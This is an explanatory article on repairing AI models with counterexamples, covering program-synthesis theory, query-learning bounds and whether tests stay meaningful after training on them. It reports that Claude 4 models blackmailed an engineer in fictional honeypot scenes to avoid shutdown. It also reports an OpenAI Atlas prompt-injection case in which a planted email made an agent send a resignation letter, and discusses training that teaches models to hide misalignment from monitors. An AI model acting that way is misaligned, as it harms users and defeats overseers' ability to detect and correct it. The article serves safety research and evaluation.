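# Using counterexamples to repair AI models rather than only to reject them

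## What a counterexample is, and three ways to use one

A counterexample is a specific input or scenario on which a model breaks a stated requirement. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a single case that refutes a general claim. In AI development, a counterexample might be a photograph that an image classifier mislabels after someone alters a few pixels, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse to give. Some developers search for counterexamples with proof software, and others use red teams, which are people or programs that attack a model to find out how it fails.

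A developer who has found a counterexample can train the model on it, discard the model, or change the training method and keep the counterexample as a test. Since the 2000s, computer scientists have used counterexamples to write correct programs automatically, and they have proved that the procedure works for certain kinds of program. Most of those proofs do not apply to large neural networks, so the evidence for each choice with these networks comes mainly from experiments and developers' reports.

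### One failure, handled three ways

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a failure of the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which a language model can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. In an in-house demonstration, an attacking program placed an email in a user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated its instruction as legitimate, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. In what security researchers call prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will process, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

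The attacking program was itself a language model, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to find emails and pages that work this way. It could try a draft in a simulator, receive a full trace of the target agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before choosing a final attack.

**Direct repair** means training on the counterexample, or on close variants of it, until the model handles it. OpenAI did this when it trained updated agents against its best automated attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still worked, and shipped the resulting model to all Atlas users. Developers call this adversarial training when they do it continuously, adding new attacks on the current model to its training data. Direct repair usually takes the least work, since the developer keeps the model and the failure supplies the training material,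 but the result is harder to test. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that the updated defences flagged the resignation email. That is expected after training against attacks like it, and is very little evidence about the next email an attacker writes. A model can pass every failure it trained on and still fail related ones (overfitting to counterexamples), and rerunning the old email cannot show whether this has happened. According to Tech Digest, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful injections.

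**Rejection** means discarding the model that failed and producing another without training on the failure. OpenAI would have withdrawn the agent, trained a new one that never saw the email, and then tested it on the email. The email would keep most of its value as a test, because nothing in training taught the new model to recognise it. However, each attempt requires a new training run. If nine in ten models from the same recipe obey planted instructions, a developer should expect to need about ten runs to get one that passes. If the recipe lacks any material on the subject, every run may produce the same fault. It is hard to imagine a company doing that many full training runs over one email, but rejection is more practical for small models and short fine-tuning runs.

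**Independent revision** means changing the data, reward or method because of what the failure revealed, without training on the failure or close variants. Suppose engineers study the resignation case and conclude that the agent gives any fluent instruction the same authority, whoever wrote it. They could build training tasks about whose instructions count, without planted emails or resignations, and use the original email only as a final test. This approach depends on a diagnosis that may be wrong, but if the model passes, that is some evidence that the diagnosis was right.

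Even so, the email is no longer quite a held-out test, because held-out material plays no part in training *or in choosing how to train*. A team that checks six revisions against the email and keeps the one that passes has used the email to choose how to train, even if it never trained on it.

OpenAI also used the attack traces to improve things outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. These changes do not alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the email still tests the bare model as well as it did before, but it tests the whole product less well.

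### Specifications, verifiers and falsifiers

A counterexample is a case where a model breaks its specification, the requirement it is supposed to meet. For the Atlas agent, the specification is a written rule, roughly "do what the user asked and ignore instructions in what you read", and a grader (a person or program) that judges whether a run broke the rule. For smaller networks, engineers can write the specification as mathematics. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, build it from properties. Each property consists of a set of inputs $X$ and a set of outputs $Y$ allowed for those inputs. A network $N$ satisfies the property if $N(x) \in Y$ for every $x \in X$, and a counterexample is any $x \in X$ with $N(x) \notin Y$. For an image classifier, $X$ might be every image within a small distance of a given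 photograph, and $Y$ the outputs that rank the correct label highest.

Now give each output a score $f(y)$ that is zero or more exactly when $y$ lies in $Y$. The whole property then comes down to the sign of one number,

$$\min_{x \in X} f(N(x)),$$

and if that number is negative, a counterexample exists. A verifier is a checker that finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so when it finds none, the developer has a proof that there are none. A falsifier is a search that can find counterexamples but cannot prove their absence. Suppose a falsifier tries a million inputs and the lowest score among them is 0.3. The developer now knows that the minimum is *at most* 0.3. It could still be −5, at an input the search never reached. Red-teaming is one kind of falsification, and Boetius and colleagues put adversarial attacks on image classifiers in the same class. A counterexample from a falsifier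 is as genuine as one from a verifier; the two differ in what a developer may conclude when the search finds nothing.

Falsifiers are popular because they are fast, and there is currently no real alternative for a language model acting in the world. OpenAI's Atlas agent may encounter untrusted text in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page, and nobody has defined "stays aligned with the user's intent" as a set of permitted outputs. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

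How much a clean result from a falsifier is worth depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Compare a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails half as often. The worse model gets through all 520 prompts without a failure about 59% of the time, the better one about 77% of the time. A clean sheet therefore multiplies the odds that the tester has the worse model by only 0.77, which is close to learning nothing. If the rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean sheet cuts those odds by a factor of nearly 14. So a modest benchmark can say a good deal about common failures and hardly anything about rare ones. (The calculation treats the prompts as roughly independent trials, which is generous to a benchmark full of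 near-duplicates.)

A skilled attacker's failure can be strong evidence that a model is safe. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a single failure shifts the odds ninefold in favor of the model being safe. The strength of this evidence depends on the difference between the two rates. Developers usually report only an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model break its specification, which doesn't show that difference. If a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence about which kind it faced.

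### From the exact input to a new method

Direct repair, rejection and independent revision differ by degree, in how much detail about the failure reaches the training process. For the resignation email, the scale might run as follows.

| What the developer trains on or changes | In the resignation case | What the old email can still test |
|---|---|---|
| The exact input | That email, paired with the correct response | Whether the training took hold |
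| Paraphrases | The same request in other words, from another sender | Little more than that |
| The same kind of scenario | Other planted instructions, such as forwarding tax documents | One more member of a family the model has practised on |
| The underlying principle | Tasks about whose instructions count, with no attacks in them | Whether the principle carries over to attacks |
| A new method | A different training procedure, with the email kept out | The new model's behaviour, less whatever the developer gained by selecting on the email |

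The top two rows are direct repair and the bottom two are independent revision. People can reasonably disagree about the middle row, because it depends on what counts as a close variant. Rejection belongs at the bottom of the table or just below it, because a developer who discards the model and reruns the same recipe uses only one bit of information from the failure, that the old model did not pass.

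Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried several of these steps on one problem. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were honeypots, test scenes that offer a model an apparent chance to gain by misbehaving. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated tens of thousands of scenes similar in structure to the test and trained on responses that declined to misbehave, which is the middle row of the table. They then tried steps further down the table. They wrote conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. They trained on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants the model to have. They also added tool definitions to safety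 training that had been almost entirely plain chat.

They found that training close to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but brought no improvement on held-out automated audits. They call it risky because it weakens developers' ability to detect misalignment without much reducing the misalignment itself. But they think training directly on the problem is sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). The distinction seems right but is hard to apply. When a red team finds the resignation email, nobody knows yet whether it is a narrow fault or one symptom of a broad one, and the choice of repair depends on which it is.

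### Where the idea came from

Automatic loops driven by counterexamples are older than modern machine learning. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes an early and influential one, which repairs a simplified version of the design under test rather than the design itself. It was developed for model checking, in which software examines whether a circuit or program can ever violate its specification. Real designs have far too many states to examine one by one, so the checker works on a simplified version that lumps states together, which can produce false alarms. In the paper's example, a traffic light must always return to red. If green and yellow are merged into a single state called "go", the simplified light can apparently stay on "go" forever, because the step from green to yellow now looks like a step from "go" to itself. The real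 light never does this. The method detects that the counterexample is spurious, splits the merged state just enough to remove it, and checks again. When a counterexample is genuine, the program reports it to the user and stops. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, three such refinements led to a subtle error, which an engineer presumably then had to fix.

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) applied the loop to the program itself. The programmer writes a partial program with holes and a separate specification. A solver fills the holes so that the program is correct on a small set of inputs. A verifier then looks for an input on which the completed program is wrong. If it finds one, that input is added to the set and the solver tries again. This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, and it is certain to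 stop for programs with finitely many inputs. A toy example shows why it can be quick. Suppose the program must double a number $x$, and the sketch is "$x$ times an unknown constant". If the first input is 0, every constant works and the solver may pick 7. The counterexample $x = 1$ then rules out every constant except 2, which is correct for all inputs.

In that last step, fixing one failure also fixes the rest, which is what people want from repair. It happens here because the sketch leaves so few candidates. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, calls it an empirical hypothesis that a small set of inputs determines the solution for most sketches, and notes that one can construct sketches for which this is false.

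Researchers began applying this approach to neural networks around 2010. Boetius and colleagues place adversarial training in the same family because it also alternates between finding violations and removing them. They list work by Pulina and Tacchella (2010) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) among the methods that add counterexamples to a training set. Jha and Seshia (2015), however, point out in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that program synthesis seeks an exact solution to a formal specification, using a checker designed for the purpose, whereas machine learning usually has no formal specification and tolerates some error. Adversarial training of a language model keeps the loop but lacks both the verifier and the narrow sketch. Without the sketch, a network with billions of weights can get one email right in many ways, most of which need not involve any general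 rule about emails.

### Three questions about any repair

Where there is a formal specification and a verifier, mathematicians can try to prove that the repair loop ends, and experiments on small networks can show how long it takes. With only a falsifier, "the loop ended" means that the search stopped finding failures, which also happens when the search is weak. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved", so for Atlas the practical question is whether each round of attack takes more effort than the last. Records of successive rounds can help answer this, provided the attacker gets no weaker between them.

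The best evidence on whether a repair also fixes failures nobody has found comes from controlled experiments. Researchers set some attacks aside before the repair, then compare the success rate of those attacks with that of the attacks used in training. How much this shows depends largely on how different the reserved attacks are, since a test that only paraphrases the training attacks is easy to pass.

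Once a failure has been used to repair a model, its value as a test depends partly on how likely a model that still had the fault would be to pass after the same training. Assessing that value also requires experiments in which researchers know independently whether the fault is present, for instance because they planted it themselves, and can look for it again after the model starts to pass. Developers' own records come from full-sized models in real use, but they rarely offer that independent knowledge. A company that ships a new model, new monitoring and new instructions in one update, as OpenAI did with parts of Atlas, cannot reliably tell which change stopped the email.

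## Proofs about when a repair loop ends

A repair loop is certain to end with a correct model if one of finitely many candidates is correct, a verifier checks each candidate, and each repair preserves the earlier ones. The proof takes a few lines. Most of the later theory is about how many rounds the loop needs and what happens when there are infinitely many candidates or the verifier is weaker.

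### Why the loop ends when the candidates are finite

The CEGIS loop starts with a list of candidate programs and an empty set of test inputs. A program called the learner (the solver in the sketching example) then works with the verifier as follows.

1. The learner picks a candidate that is right on every input in the set. If no candidate is, the loop stops and reports that none meets the specification.
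2. The verifier looks for an input on which that candidate breaks the specification. If no such input exists, the loop stops and returns the candidate.
3. The learner adds the new input to the set and goes back to step 1.

Suppose there are $N$ candidates. Each counterexample is an input that the current candidate gets wrong. Once that input is in the set, step 1 can never pick that candidate again, so the loop ends after at most $N$ counterexamples, or $N-1$ if one of the candidates is correct. Any candidate the loop returns is correct, because otherwise the verifier would have found another counterexample.

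A similar argument works for infinitely many candidates if there are only finitely many inputs. Each candidate the learner picks is correct on all the counterexamples collected so far, so any counterexample the verifier returns must be new, and the inputs eventually run out. This is why the loop of Solar-Lezama and colleagues always stops on programs with finitely many inputs.

In a small example, the hidden rule is "$x$ is at least 11", for whole numbers $x$ from 0 to 15. The learner starts with only the rule's form, "$x$ is at least $t$", where $t$ is a whole number from 0 to 16, so there are 17 candidates.

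A learner that always picks the smallest $t$ still possible starts with $t = 0$, which accepts every number and is therefore wrong on 0 through 10. If the verifier returns the smallest wrong input, 0, the learner moves to $t = 1$. The verifier then returns 1, the learner moves to 2, and so on, for 11 counterexamples in all. If the verifier returns the largest wrong input instead, the first counterexample is 10. That rules out every threshold up to 10, so the learner's next pick is correct.

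A learner that picks the middle candidate depends much less on the verifier. Its first guess, 8, is wrong on 8, 9 and 10, and any one of these counterexamples rules out all thresholds from 0 to 8. Each counterexample to a middle guess rules out that guess and every candidate on one side of it, so the 17 candidates shrink to at most 8, then 4, 2 and 1. Four counterexamples are therefore enough to find any hidden threshold, whichever ones the verifier returns.

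Now suppose the learner fixes only the latest counterexample. It guesses 10, and the verifier returns the input 10, which the rule should reject. The learner switches to 12, which handles that input correctly but wrongly rejects 11. The verifier returns 11, and the learner goes back to 10. This loop never ends, even though there are only 17 candidates.

When the list of candidates is long, the loop is practical only if each counterexample removes many of them. In *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2021) worked on designs for randomised systems, such as a protocol for a ring of network stations. Their counterexamples are parts of a failing design that are enough to break the specification. If such a part depends on design choice X but not on choice Y, the current setting of X fails with every setting of Y, so the learner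 can drop all of those designs together. Combining this with a method that computes bounds for many designs at once cut the search time on a space of 3.1 million candidates from a day to minutes.

### Equivalence queries and the halving bound

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied the exchange between learner and verifier in general terms. The learner guesses an unknown set, a step she calls an equivalence query. The verifier replies "yes" or returns an element that is in only one of the two sets. Her bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the element.

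The middle-candidate strategy generalises to a majority vote, which for thresholds selects a middle threshold. The learner submits the set of inputs that a majority of the remaining candidates include. If this set is wrong about some input, at least half of the remaining candidates were also wrong about it and are eliminated. With $N$ candidates, the loop therefore ends after at most $\log_2 N$ counterexamples.

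In other problems the majority vote may not match any candidate. Suppose the secret is a string of $n$ binary digits, and each candidate accepts exactly one string. If the learner has to submit one of the candidates, an opponent can always return the guessed string as the counterexample, which rules out only that string. The learner may then need $2^n - 1$ queries, or 1,048,575 when $n$ is 20. When more than two strings are left, the majority vote rejects every string. No candidate does this, but the vote is wrong only about the secret string, so the first counterexample must be the secret string.

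Learning theorists call a learner *proper* if it submits only members of the candidate class. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that updating the parameters of a fixed architecture is proper learning. They also give an example in which the candidates are rankings and a majority vote can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is not a ranking.

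Voting also takes a lot of computation. Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of the remaining candidates is infeasible in most domains, although some have enough structure for a shortcut. One of the small aircraft-control networks that Boetius and colleagues repaired has 13,305 weights and biases, which at 32 bits each gives $2^{425{,}760}$ possible networks. The halving bound allows at most a manageable 425,760 counterexamples, but nobody can evaluate all $2^{425{,}760}$ networks to find the majority output.

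### Random samples in place of a verifier

Angluin realised that a human expert may be unable to answer an equivalence query exactly, so she considered a substitute. The learner replaces the $i$-th equivalence query with $q_i$ correctly labelled inputs, drawn at random from some fixed distribution. If the guess is wrong on any of them, the learner has its counterexample; otherwise, it treats the answer as "yes".

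A guess that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs survives $q_i$ draws with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i}$. We want the chance of *ever* accepting such a guess to stay below $\delta$. One way is to allow the $i$-th query a chance of $\delta/2^i$, since these add up to no more than $\delta$. That requires

$$q_i \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right).$$

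For an error rate of 1% and a 5% risk of accepting a bad guess, the first query takes 369 samples and the tenth takes 993. Later queries need more samples because each round adds another chance of accepting a bad guess.

The loop now ends with a model that is *probably nearly right* for inputs from the same distribution as the samples. In the secret-string problem, Angluin shows that the number of samples needed for this grows only in proportion to $n$, whereas exact queries can take $2^n - 1$ rounds. Fewer samples are enough because, if the secret string rarely comes up, a learner can guess another rare string and almost never make an error. The guarantee doesn't rule out rare failures, which are often what a red team is looking for.

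### When nobody chooses the counterexamples against the learner

An opponent who always returns the least useful counterexample is a pessimistic model of most testing. In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) instead had the verifier draw the counterexample at random, from a known distribution, among the inputs on which the guess is wrong. They prove that a proper learner then needs at most $\log_2 N$ queries on average, whereas an opponent could force on the order of $N$. In the secret-string example, a wrong guess differs from the truth on exactly two strings, the guess and the secret, so a uniform draw reveals the secret half the time. The learner therefore needs about two counterexamples on average, instead of up to a million.

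A very simple learner can do well in this setting. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) analyses one that draws its guess at random from the candidates still consistent with every counterexample. The learner has to know the distribution the correct candidate came from. This is much like rejection, since a developer who discards failed models and reruns a training recipe until one passes every stored counterexample is also drawing at random from the consistent candidates. The bound would carry over if the correct model were a typical product of the recipe, which is a large assumption. Each round also tends to take more training runs than the last, because fewer models from the recipe pass a longer list of counterexamples.

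Braverman and colleagues extend these results, with a view to deployed models that developers revise when users flag bad responses. They require that the choice of counterexample not depend on which of the two rules is the guess and which is the truth. A random draw satisfies this condition, as does returning the simplest input on which the rules disagree. The opponent in the secret-string problem violates it because it always returns the learner's guess.

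The core of their proof compares a guess $h$ with the truth $c$ on an input $x$ where they disagree. The candidates that agree with $h$ on $x$ and those that agree with $c$ on $x$ form two groups with no overlap, so at most one group can contain more than half of the candidates. Suppose the learner draws $h$ from the same distribution as $c$. Swapping the two doesn't affect the choice of $x$, so the group that agrees with $c$ has this majority at most half the time. Otherwise, the counterexample removes at least half of the candidates. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, then gives the learner a way of drawing guesses that does equally well whatever the truth is.

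They get a sharper bound from the Littlestone dimension, the largest $d$ for which someone can ask $d$ yes-or-no questions, each depending on the earlier answers, with every possible sequence of answers fitting some candidate. It is 4 for the 17 thresholds and 1 for the secret strings. With a suitable learner, the expected number of rounds is at most proportional to $d$, and every class has an even-handed way of choosing counterexamples that forces about that many. The verifier that returned the smallest wrong input in the threshold example was also even-handed, so those 11 rounds were due to the learner's strategy.

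The bound on the number of rounds is worse if a counterexample arrives without the right answer, as when a user only marks a response as wrong. With $k$ possible answers, the bound rises to the order of $d\,k\log k$, and some classes need that many rounds.

With infinitely many candidates, no bound on the number of rounds holds for every possible truth, even when $d$ is 1. Suppose the truth is a secret whole number, and counterexamples are drawn from a distribution in which larger numbers are much rarer. If the secret is very large, nearly every reply is the learner's own wrong guess, and for any number of rounds, some secret is large enough to require more. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a bound of $d$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, by averaging over secrets that are also random.

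### What a better counterexample can and cannot do

When there are infinitely many candidate programs, a repair loop may never reach the right one. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) studied whether better counterexamples would let a loop find more programs. Their learner receives a stream of examples of correct behaviour as well as counterexamples. It succeeds if, after a finite number of rounds, it chooses the right program and never changes it again. This is a weaker guarantee than a developer would want, because the learner does not have to recognise that it has finished.

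One candidate for a "good mistake" is the smallest counterexample in some fixed order. In the paper's example, the target is a rectangle on a grid with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and counterexamples are ordered by distance from the centre. A learner that starts by accepting every point might receive (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which determine the rectangle's edges. An arbitrary counterexample could be a million units from the centre.

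Yet Jha and Seshia prove that minimal counterexamples do not let a learner solve any problem it couldn't solve with arbitrary ones. Given any counterexample, the learner can find the smallest one by submitting each smaller input as a one-element candidate and checking whether the verifier rejects it. If the original counterexample was the number $c$, this takes up to $c$ extra queries. A good counterexample can therefore still save a lot of time, as the choice between 0 and 10 did in the threshold example.

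A restricted verifier, on the other hand, can put some programs out of reach. Jha and Seshia consider one that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example the learner has already received. It resembles a tester who makes small changes to runs that worked. Let the candidates be {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, together with the set of *all* whole numbers. If the target is {0, …, 5}, every number that a guess wrongly accepts is larger than every correct example. This verifier therefore stays silent even when the guess is "all whole numbers". The learner has only correct examples to go on, and no finite run of those shows whether the numbers stop at 5 or continue for ever. An unrestricted verifier would simply object to the infinite guess. (Jha and Seshia use the finite sets alone, which is not quite enough, because a learner could find the right one by always guessing up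 to the largest number so far.)

A verifier that returns only counterexamples below a fixed size fails on the same candidates once the target set includes elements larger than that size. Likewise, a red team that only tries conversations of up to ten turns cannot distinguish two models that differ only in longer conversations, however many rounds it runs.

The history-bounded verifier sometimes helps a learner with a fixed amount of memory. Such a learner cannot store every correct example, but the verifier's replies depend on those examples, so the learner can recover what it had no room to store by submitting test candidates and noting which ones the verifier rejects. With limited memory, therefore, each verifier lets the learner solve problems that it could not solve with the other. Jha and Seshia (2015) show that this advantage disappears when memory is unlimited, and the history-bounded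 verifier is then strictly weaker than the unrestricted one.

In the 2015 paper, Jha and Seshia also study speed for finite lists of candidates, where success is certain. Finding the smallest set of counterexamples that singles out the right program is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. They also give a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. This bound is the teaching dimension, the number of labelled examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest candidate in the class. It is two for the thresholds (for instance, "10 is out" and "11 is in"). The threshold learner that finished after one counterexample did not really beat this bound, because the verifier's final "yes" also gave it information.

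### Repair with infinitely many constraints

Mathematicians usually treat a neural network's weights and inputs as continuous, so neither the candidates nor the inputs form a finite list. Boetius and colleagues approach repair as an optimisation problem. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the network $N_\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ measure how badly it does its ordinary job. As before, $f$ is a score that is zero or more exactly when an output is allowed. The developer wants to

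$$\text{minimise } J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(N_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

Every input in $X$ adds a constraint, so there are infinitely many. The repair loop solves a series of easier problems, each containing only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far. After each solution, a verifier finds the input with the lowest score. If that score is negative, the input joins the list. If the loop ends, the result solves the full problem. It satisfies every constraint, and nothing else that does so can have a lower $J$, because $J$ was already as low as possible with fewer constraints. (If the optimiser finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem.)

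Whether the loop ends depends on where the worst input can be. In a linear regression model with a linear specification, the score changes linearly with the input, so if $X$ is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides, the lowest score is always at a corner. There are finitely many corners, and the loop can't find the same one twice, so it ends.

The proof for linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons is similar. (A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that is negative.) If one input increases while the others stay fixed, the score either never falls or never rises. A worst input can therefore be moved to a corner of the box, one input value at a time, without raising the score. The number of corners is finite but can be very large, since a box with $d$ inputs has $2^d$ corners and a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs.

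The loop can fail to end when the inputs are unbounded. Boetius and colleagues construct a network with a single weight $\theta$, where the requirement is

$$\max(0,\theta - x) + \max(0,-\theta) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every real number } x,$$

and the cost is $J(\theta) = \max(0, -\theta)$. Setting $\theta = -1$ meets the requirement for every $x$, at a cost of 1. But the loop begins by minimising the cost alone, so it might start at $\theta = 1$, which costs nothing and fails at $x = 1$. Raising $\theta$ to 2 fixes that input and still costs nothing, but it fails at $x = 2$. Raising $\theta$ to 3 fixes that one, and so on for ever. Each patch is free and the general solution is not, so the loop keeps patching and gets further from the solution every time. Nothing in this theory comes closer to overfitting to counterexamples. (Their formal proposition uses a version with two weights, in which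 some runs end and others do not.)

Their other negative result concerns verifiers that stop at the first counterexample they find instead of looking for the worst. The requirement is now $\theta - x \ge 0$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1, and the learner minimizes $|\theta|$, so the best answer is $\theta = 1$. A verifier that returns the worst input gives $x = 1$, and the loop ends after one repair. A verifier that stops early could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each time, the learner raises $\theta$ just enough to fix the latest input, so $\theta$ never gets past 1/2 and the loop never ends. This is the threshold example with a continuous scale in place of 17 candidates, and it shows that with arbitrary counterexamples the loop isn't guaranteed to end even for a linear model.

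This is consistent with Jha and Seshia's result that arbitrary counterexamples are as powerful as minimal ones, because their learner can follow any strategy and make extra queries, whereas the learner here always makes the smallest repair. If it instead moved 0.1 past each counterexample, it would need at most ten counterexamples and finish at a $\theta$ of no more than 1.1.

For ordinary networks with bounded inputs, such as images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop must end. The argument about corners fails because the worst input may be anywhere inside the input box and can move whenever the weights change. The argument against termination also fails, because counterexamples inside a bounded box cannot grow without bound. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) likewise gives no general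 guarantee that the loop will end, though with a verifier the result is safe if it does. No proof either way seems to have appeared since. In experiments by Boetius and colleagues, loops that used arbitrary counterexamples mostly ended.

Part of the reason may be that practical repairs often overshoot slightly. Suppose every repair must leave a score of at least $\varepsilon$ at each stored counterexample, and every network's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Each new counterexample must then be more than $\varepsilon/L$ away from every stored one. A bounded set has room for only finitely many such points, so the loop must end. However, the bound on the number of rounds can be very large. With five input variables between 0 and 1 and a minimum separation of 0.1 along at least one axis, it is about 160,000, and with hundreds of variables it is too large to be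 useful in practice.

### Which assumptions fail for a language model with a red team

The proof for finite inputs formally applies to a language model, whose prompts consist of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5{,}000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens each, so nobody will ever reach the proof's limit on the number of rounds.

Replacing the verifier with a red team does not make the loop any longer. Each genuine failure the red team finds rules out the current candidate, so the counting argument still holds. But the developer no longer has a proof that the final model is correct.

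The requirement that repairs accumulate is easier to violate. In the proofs, the learner satisfies every stored counterexample exactly. When developers train a language model on new failures, they change weights that also produce its behaviour on the old ones, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that earlier repairs will hold. The model can then return to earlier errors, like the learner that alternated between 10 and 12. Developers can guard against this by rerunning all the old counterexamples and rejecting any update that makes one fail again. That restores the assumption for those inputs, but it also means using them to choose the model.

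The proofs also require that a correct answer exists and doesn't change. The graders that apply a language model's written rules sometimes disagree, and if the same prompt enters the training set once as acceptable and once as a violation, no model can satisfy both labels. Braverman and colleagues allow the correct answer to change between rounds, but only if it still agrees with every label the learner has received. If a company relaxes its policy on medical questions, the new policy contradicts the labels on some of its old counterexamples, which breaks that condition.

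The encouraging bounds for random counterexamples probably fit complaints from ordinary users better than they fit attacks. An attacker has no reason to pick a failure from which the developer can learn much, and may prefer one of a hundred variants that each seem to need a separate fix. Complaints, however, often arrive without a correct response. The bound is then of order $d\,k\log k$, where $k$ is the number of possible responses, and for a language model $k$ is so large that the bound is useless. Developers can avoid this by writing or generating a good response to each failure, if they know what a good response is.

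A developer can ask how long each search runs before it finds the next failure, rather than when the loop ends. Braverman and colleagues suggest studying this for classes where their bounds do not apply. If inputs arrive at random and the first failure turns up after $n$ of them, the error rate is probably around $1/n$. A red team could similarly count its attempts before the first success in each round, as long as it searches the same way every time.

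## What passing a test shows after the model was trained on it

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model has no fault if a faulty model would probably have passed too. Training on the test can make that more likely, because a model can come to pass either by losing the fault or by no longer showing it in the cases the test covers.

### Rejecting models until one passes

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued that discarding models that fail a test is very different from training models to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, summarises his example. A developer has a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a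 model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks again.

Out of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned. Nine from each group pass the test, so half of the 18 passing models are aligned, and a pass raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. Each run has an 18% chance of passing, so the developer will need 1/0.18, or about 5.6, runs on average to get a pass, although about one time in seven it will take more than ten. Only one of the 82 rejected models is aligned, so rejection wastes very little in this example.

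The alternative is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a neighbour, with nearly the same weights, that passes and is just as misaligned. Training will then probably move a failing model to its passing neighbour. All 90 misaligned models now pass along with the 10 aligned ones, so a passing model still has a 10% chance of being aligned.

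The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% is MacDermott's acknowledged guess about what training will produce. He offers a comparison to make it plausible. Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she asks strangers to translate a sentence until one can. Bob has the same aim but puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first passer-by who speaks no French gets a translation from ChatGPT and collects the money. Both used the same test, but only Bob gave people a reason to prepare for it.

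### Training changes the base rate as well as the test

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Let $A$ mean that the model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

The last fraction is the base odds, here 1 to 9. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.1 = 9. Their product is 1, or even odds, which matches the 50% from before.

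A published reply to MacDermott points out that both factors depend on how the developer trains. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio but may also raise the base odds, and the product of the two is what matters. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The first effect raises the base odds, and the second lowers the likelihood ratio.

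Suppose training makes every model pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a pass is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a model is aligned is just the new base rate. Training therefore beats rejection only if it raises the base rate above 50%. Raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of alignment by nine, which exactly offsets the loss of the test's original likelihood ratio of nine.

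If training only partly weakens the test, the developer can still reject models that fail it afterward. The table shows the base rate then needed to match the 50% from pure rejection, assuming 90% of aligned models pass throughout.

| Misaligned models that pass after training | Likelihood ratio | Base rate needed to break even | Expected runs at that base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (test undamaged) | 9 | 10% | 5.6 |
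| 30% | 3 | 25% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 40% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 1.1 |

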